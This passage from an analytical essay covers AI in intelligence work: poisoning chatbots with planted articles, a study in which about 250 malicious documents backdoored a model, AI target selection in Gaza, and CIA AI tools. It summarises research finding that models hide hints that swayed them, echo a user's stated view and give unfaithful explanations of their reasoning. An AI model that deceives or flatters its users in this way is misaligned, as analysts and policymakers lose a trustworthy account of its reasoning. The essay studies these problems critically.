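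It is unclear how well the campaign works. The team claimed success but gave Axios no data, and when Axios searched ChatGPT using language from one of the sites, the answer cited none of the sites. The news outlet Drop Site reported that Copilot did cite Parscale's sites. Drop Site also asked several chatbots about one site. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned that it was distributed on Israel's behalf, but Copilot and Perplexity did not.

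Drop Site also cites an Anthropic study in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to give a model, whatever its size, a "backdoor", meaning hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. This suggests that an attacker may need only a small number of documents rather than a fixed share of an enormous training set. The study does not show that 250 articles could change a model's answers about a war.

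Siman-Tov's November 2025 article in The Jerusalem Post, on algorithms and the fight for Israel's legitimacy, has little bearing on the problem of false material reaching analysts through AI. It is about public opinion and the need to compete through livestreams and viral feeds.

Siman-Tov and Even expected AI to help detect fakes by checking a source's record of inaccurate reports and comparing its information with other sources. But they also noted that AI makes forgery easier, citing a video in which an actor impersonated Barack Obama. The Times of Israel later described a network of pages that used AI-generated images of Israeli soldiers and fake military funerals to attract nationalist readers. Private investigators traced the pages to fake profiles linked to foreign phone numbers and earlier influence operations. Such tracing remains useful even when an image looks perfect. Comparing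 sources is less reliable, because many sites repeating the same false story can look like independent confirmation.

### One mistake, many times

People make mistakes too, but they tend to make different ones. Siman-Tov and Even, again following CRS, warned that an AI system can repeat an error many times at high speed, and in several machines at once. Their example was a system that mistakes workers carrying tools for combatants.

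If three analysts each misread one picture in ten, and their errors are independent, all three will misread the same picture only once in a thousand. Three copies of one AI system with the same error rate will all be wrong one time in ten, because they make the same mistakes. The extra copies let an agency process more pictures, but they don't provide an independent check. Siman-Tov and Even added that operators may introduce errors by "correcting" a sound conclusion that looks irrational, and that the source of an error is hard to find when the machine cannot produce a record of what it did.

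Speed becomes more dangerous when the system is connected to a weapon. By 2020, they wrote, technology could already detect armed infiltrators at a border and open fire, and the main restriction on doing this without human involvement was ethical. They feared that the need to react quickly would tempt people to rely increasingly on machines, until a machine might decide to use a strategic weapon. One side's system could classify an exercise as preparation for an attack and raise its forces' readiness, and the other side's system could then classify that response the same way. They presented this as a future risk and gave no example of it happening.

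### AI and the choice of targets in Gaza

Siman-Tov wrote in a 2022 article that the May 2021 operation in Gaza was the first campaign in which Israeli military intelligence used AI to identify many targets in real time. The algorithms combined many layers of geographic information and looked for anomalies. Siman-Tov did not say how many of the targets were correctly identified, but warned that making a machine responsible for attacks could have devastating consequences.

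The dispute grew after October 2023. According to Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'*, which summarises a Washington Post report, the military used a system called the Gospel to produce more targets as it ran short of prepared ones in Gaza. The Post report raised concerns about more civilian casualties and weaker human intelligence. The allegations became more serious in April 2024, when six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike.

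The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. Nagel likewise insists that only humans make life-and-death decisions. He was responding to a 2026 film based partly on anonymous interviews with 24 intelligence soldiers, which he had not watched and did not intend to watch.

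The two sides partly disagree about facts that outsiders cannot check. But human approval does not settle the matter, because its value depends on what the person does before giving it. Someone who has 20 seconds mostly just signs off, and provides much less of a check than someone who spends an hour looking for evidence that the system is wrong. If the officers' figures are right, a 10% error rate across 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 mistaken identifications, which is the repeated error that Siman-Tov and Even had warned about.

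In 2022, Siman-Tov advised introducing AI first in intelligence work that does not endanger life, and building cautious professionals' trust in the technology. This is sensible, since an agency can learn from a bad summary with much less harm than from a bad strike. But the military had already used AI to find targets a year earlier. It is also harder than it sounds to tell which work endangers life, because a translation of a phone call may become the evidence for an attack.

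Trust is also a doubtful goal if it carries over from one task to another. Translating ten thousand calls well shows that a system can translate similar calls, but not that it can tell a fighter from a neighbour who borrowed the phone. An agency that follows Siman-Tov's advice would need to test the system again for each new use and keep checking it after the results look good.

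## How does AI change the analyst's job and the link with policymakers?

Three years before the article on AI, Siman-Tov and the political scientist Shay Hershkovitz asked how close intelligence officers should be to the leaders they serve. The traditional view is that officers should keep some distance. Sherman Kent, the main proponent of the intelligence cycle, thought that getting too close made intelligence less objective and gave leaders less reason to trust it. Siman-Tov and Hershkovitz preferred a "cooperative approach", in which officers and leaders work out together what a situation means and use that understanding to shape policy.

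Their argument starts from the difference between tactical questions, such as whether a platoon of tanks is at a certain spot, and strategic ones, such as whether a regime is stable. The first has one answer, which anyone with a satellite photograph can see, but the answer to the second depends on who is asking. Egypt's president wants to know about his own survival, while Israel may mainly want to know whether the peace treaty will last. Israeli governments last little more than two years on average, yet many Israelis consider their system stable, though a foreign investor might not. So an officer who doesn't know what the leader is trying to achieve may answer the wrong question.

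Siman-Tov and Hershkovitz conclude that strategic assessments should be judged by their relevance to the decision instead of their objectivity. This goes too far, because although a leader's purpose determines which question is worth asking, the answer to a precise question doesn't depend on the leader. Whether a president will still be in office in a year is as factual a question as where tanks are located, though much harder to answer. An assessment can also be very relevant to a government's policy and still be false, as was the belief that Hamas was deterred.

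They recognised the danger that intelligence could become the policymaker's tool, as critics alleged of Western assessments of Iraq in 2003. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, describes how the United States responded to that failure with a 2004 law, which led to written standards that require analysis to be objective and independent of political considerations. Such rules are of limited use to analysts who fear for their jobs. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and withdrawn security clearances are teaching American intelligence officers to keep silent.

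Leaders have their own reasons to avoid working closely with intelligence officers. Israeli leaders kept the intelligence community out of several political initiatives, including the peace initiative with Egypt and the Oslo process, partly to prevent leaks. Leaders also tend to want forecasts and solutions, while officers offer vague scenarios full of qualifications. Siman-Tov and Hershkovitz advised officers to stop claiming to predict the future and to set out a range of possibilities that would help leaders manage risk.

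### From occasional reports to a running picture

AI could provide this kind of help much faster. A national intelligence assessment takes so long to prepare that agencies can produce only a few. In 2020, Siman-Tov and Even expected AI to help keep assessments continuously up to date, so that leaders could consult them at any time.

The system would also combine intelligence about the enemy, the "red side", with information about one's own forces, the "blue side". Suppose an enemy moves a brigade towards the border. On a map that shows only the red side, this looks like preparation for an attack. If the map also shows that Israel called up reservists the day before, analysts can see that the brigade may be responding to the call-up. The 2017 article had criticized officers for leaving the effects of their own side's actions out of their assessments, and a combined picture would make this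 harder.

Constant updating has drawbacks, however. In the essay *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, an American naval intelligence analyst, argues that platforms that reward speed can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain. If a prime minister sees the estimated chance of war go from 12% to 15% and back to 11% in one afternoon, the changes may be noise. It would help to show which new report caused each change, or to withhold changes too small to affect a decision.

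Siman-Tov and Even were more ambivalent about simulations. Simulating a war before starting it might restrain leaders by helping them avoid a miscalculation. But leaders might also treat simulations "as if they were crystal balls" and launch an operation because an optimistic one tempted them.

Suppose the enemy gives up within ten days in 80 out of 100 simulated wars, but every simulation assumes that the enemy's main ally stays out. The chance of a quick victory is 80% only if that assumption holds and the rest of the model is right. If the ally joins in, the chance might fall to 20%. An analyst in the room can explain this to a leader who may never learn it from a screen, which is a good argument for the cooperative approach.

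### Would leaders believe a machine?

Siman-Tov and Even expected leaders to resist assessments that came from a machine without a person to explain them. Leaders make the final decisions, and most need to understand the logic behind a recommendation, a point they take from CRS. They thought this resistance would change only after a series of accurate strategic predictions, or once machines could answer questions and explain their assessments in enough detail to satisfy decision makers.

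When an event is rare, a record of accurate predictions is weak evidence that a system can foresee it. If one war breaks out in ten years, a system that predicts "no war" every month will be right 119 times out of 120 and still miss the war. An agency would therefore have to check whether its system does better than always predicting "no war". It could also test the system on more frequent events, such as whether a ceasefire will hold for another week, though success there would not prove that the system can foresee a war.

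Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to communicate AI-based intelligence to senior officials. Decision makers were more willing to trust such intelligence when sources that did not involve AI supported it, according to a summary by techUK (2024). This suggests that corroboration can also help win leaders' trust, without requiring an explanation from the AI. But the supporting source has to be independent. For example, a satellite photograph does not confirm an AI assessment based on the same photograph.

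### Do a model's reasons explain its answer?

Language models can now answer a minister's questions at any length and give reasons for whatever they conclude. Siman-Tov and Even were waiting for this, at least in form. But recent tests give mixed results on whether these explanations are "faithful", meaning that they reflect how the model reached its answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. For example, they gave a model a description of a patient, and it predicted whether the patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. A faithful explanation should improve the second model's prediction.

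The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, delivering between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. For example, if the second model is right 80 times out of 100 without the explanation and 86 times with it, it has gained 6 of a possible 20, or 30%. Models also explained themselves better than other models could explain them, even when the others were stronger. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong.

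One of these cases involved a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. Anyone who had relied on its reasonable-sounding principle to predict the second decision would have been wrong.

Larger models may not solve this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were consistently better at identifying changes to a text that would reverse their own answers, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and faithfulness among the leading companies' proprietary models.

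Other researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether the model mentions it. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models mentioned the hint in only about 21% of cases, but when Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed one, they nearly always answered yes. The 21% figure somewhat overstates the problem because it includes cases where the model ignored the hint and had little reason to mention it. The later yes answers are also doubtful, because when Mehta told models in advance to report any hints, they reported them in 68% of the questions that had none.

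Models followed hints such as "A user who is usually correct believes the answer is B" more often than other kinds of hint, which is the most worrying result for an intelligence agency. An analyst might similarly mention to a model that the minister thinks Iran is bluffing. The model could then agree with the minister and give several good reasons without citing the minister's opinion. This would make the old danger of intelligence that suits the policymaker harder to notice.

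Many models write out their reasoning before they give an answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of these reasoning texts but in none of its final answers. These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search, but the gap is large. An agency that gives its readers only the answer may be discarding the best evidence of what influenced that answer.

An explanation can be useful even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe how the model reached its conclusion. If a model predicts that war is unlikely and cites three reports of soldiers going on leave, an analyst can read the reports and judge whether they support the prediction. We treat human experts in much the same way, since they don't always know why they first believed something. Faithfulness matters more when someone is deciding whether to trust the system on the next case,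 where nobody has checked the evidence yet. Siman-Tov and Even's test was whether an explanation would satisfy decision makers, and a model can pass that test with a false account of its reasoning.

### The CIA's AI "coworkers"

The CIA plans to keep human analysts between AI and policymakers. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "coworkers" that will help analysts draft key judgments, edit their text, compare drafts with the agency's professional standards, and flag trends for people to review, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but he expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

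The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, compared with the roughly 140 that Siman-Tov and Even cited from CRS. It had also used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human involvement, but SCSP, which hosted Ellis's speech, calls it "AI-assisted" in its summary, *AI+Intelligence Summit*. Only a report written without human involvement would test Siman-Tov and Even's expectation about machine assessments without human mediation.

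Drafting key judgments is hard to separate from thinking, because in a key judgment the analyst states what the information means. An analyst who starts from a machine's draft may improve its wording without questioning its conclusion. Analysts could guard against this by writing down their own judgment before they see the machine's.

Comparing drafts with professional standards is a more modest and probably safer task. McMahon gives the example of a surveillance team following a suspected spy who drives through red lights and goes the wrong way down a one-way street. An AI tool should report these facts separately from the interpretation that the driver was trying to escape surveillance. Software could check whether a draft does this and whether it considers another explanation, such as drunk driving. But a draft can meet every standard and still be wrong, so McMahon insists that the human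 analyst remain responsible for the assessment.

At the same event, the former CIA executive Wayne McCool said that analysts should be free to experiment with AI without exposing policymakers to unrefined results. This conflicts with the idea that leaders could consult a machine's continuously updated assessment whenever they liked. An agency can do both only if someone reviews the updates before leaders see them, which causes some delay.

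Some people at the CIA want to go much further. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), an article in the agency's journal that does not represent its official position, proposes replacing the intelligence cycle with teams of people and AI that collect, analyse and distribute information at the same time. These teams would also design ways to influence adversaries and assess the results. *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?* (Russo, 2026) objects that this could blur the line between analysis and advocacy. The objection is strong because a team that has designed an operation has an obvious interest in finding that it worked. Siman-Tov and Hershkovitz also wanted officers to help shape policy, but through discussions with leaders in which someone can still disagree.

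### New jobs, old walls

Direct access to machine-translated material saves analysts time, but it also removes a person who might have known that the speaker always exaggerates, or that "the wedding" is a code word. Either the analyst has to learn these things or the system has to include the collector's notes with the translation.

In 2022, Siman-Tov wrote that intelligence units also needed new roles, including information researchers and information specialists. An information researcher analyses large stores of data, for instance by mapping networks of people or studying locations. An information specialist turns an intelligence problem into one that a machine can learn to solve, directs data collection for it and studies the system's errors.

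Suppose an agency wants to know which companies supply parts for Hezbollah's drones. The information researcher might combine shipping records and company registers, and notice that two apparently unrelated importers share a director. The information specialist would train a system to pick out likely suppliers and decide how to measure its success. If 20 out of 1,000 companies are suppliers, a system that clears every company is 98% accurate but finds no suppliers. The specialist should therefore measure how many of the 20 the system finds and how many other companies it wrongly flags.

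Other analysts don't need to become AI experts, but Siman-Tov and Even thought they should all understand how AI fits into their work, a view they found in a 2019 American intelligence strategy. They focused on training researchers, but the British study suggests that leaders need training too. Leaders' technical knowledge varied greatly, and participants repeatedly said that leaders should understand the basics before relying on AI for important decisions.

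Siman-Tov and Even expected agencies to need fewer people in some fields and more in others, especially to develop and run AI systems, but they gave no numbers. They also expected some researchers to resist, out of fear for their jobs or because they could not adjust closed commercial software when circumstances changed. In its summary, SCSP describes the CIA's plans more hopefully, as a way to free officers from routine sifting so they have more time for critical thinking and mentoring. But many beginners learn which sources to trust by doing routine work, so an agency that automates it will have to teach that skill another way.

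Agencies will also depend more on private companies, whose developers sometimes object to how governments use their software, as Siman-Tov and Even noted, drawing on CRS. A serious dispute arose in early 2026 when Anthropic refused to ease restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Defense One, the US defence secretary labelled its products a "supply chain risk" and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out, which the company challenged in court. Ellis did not name Anthropic, but said that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI and wanted several suppliers.

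Agencies' long-standing reluctance to connect their databases may be the hardest organisational problem. Siman-Tov and Even hoped that AI would bring collectors and researchers together and help specialists on one country notice a development that had already begun in another, as when the Arab Spring spread from Tunisia. Both depend on connected databases. American agencies are still working on this problem too. In 2026 the CIA turned its digital innovation office into a directorate that will focus on cybersecurity and data infrastructure, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026).

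The reluctance is partly reasonable. A thief who breaks into one connected system may get everything, and an AI summary could expose an informant by including a detail that only that person knew. Agencies could start with a system where a researcher can see that another unit holds relevant material and whom to ask about it, but not the material itself. This would be slower than a fully shared database, but it would protect informants.
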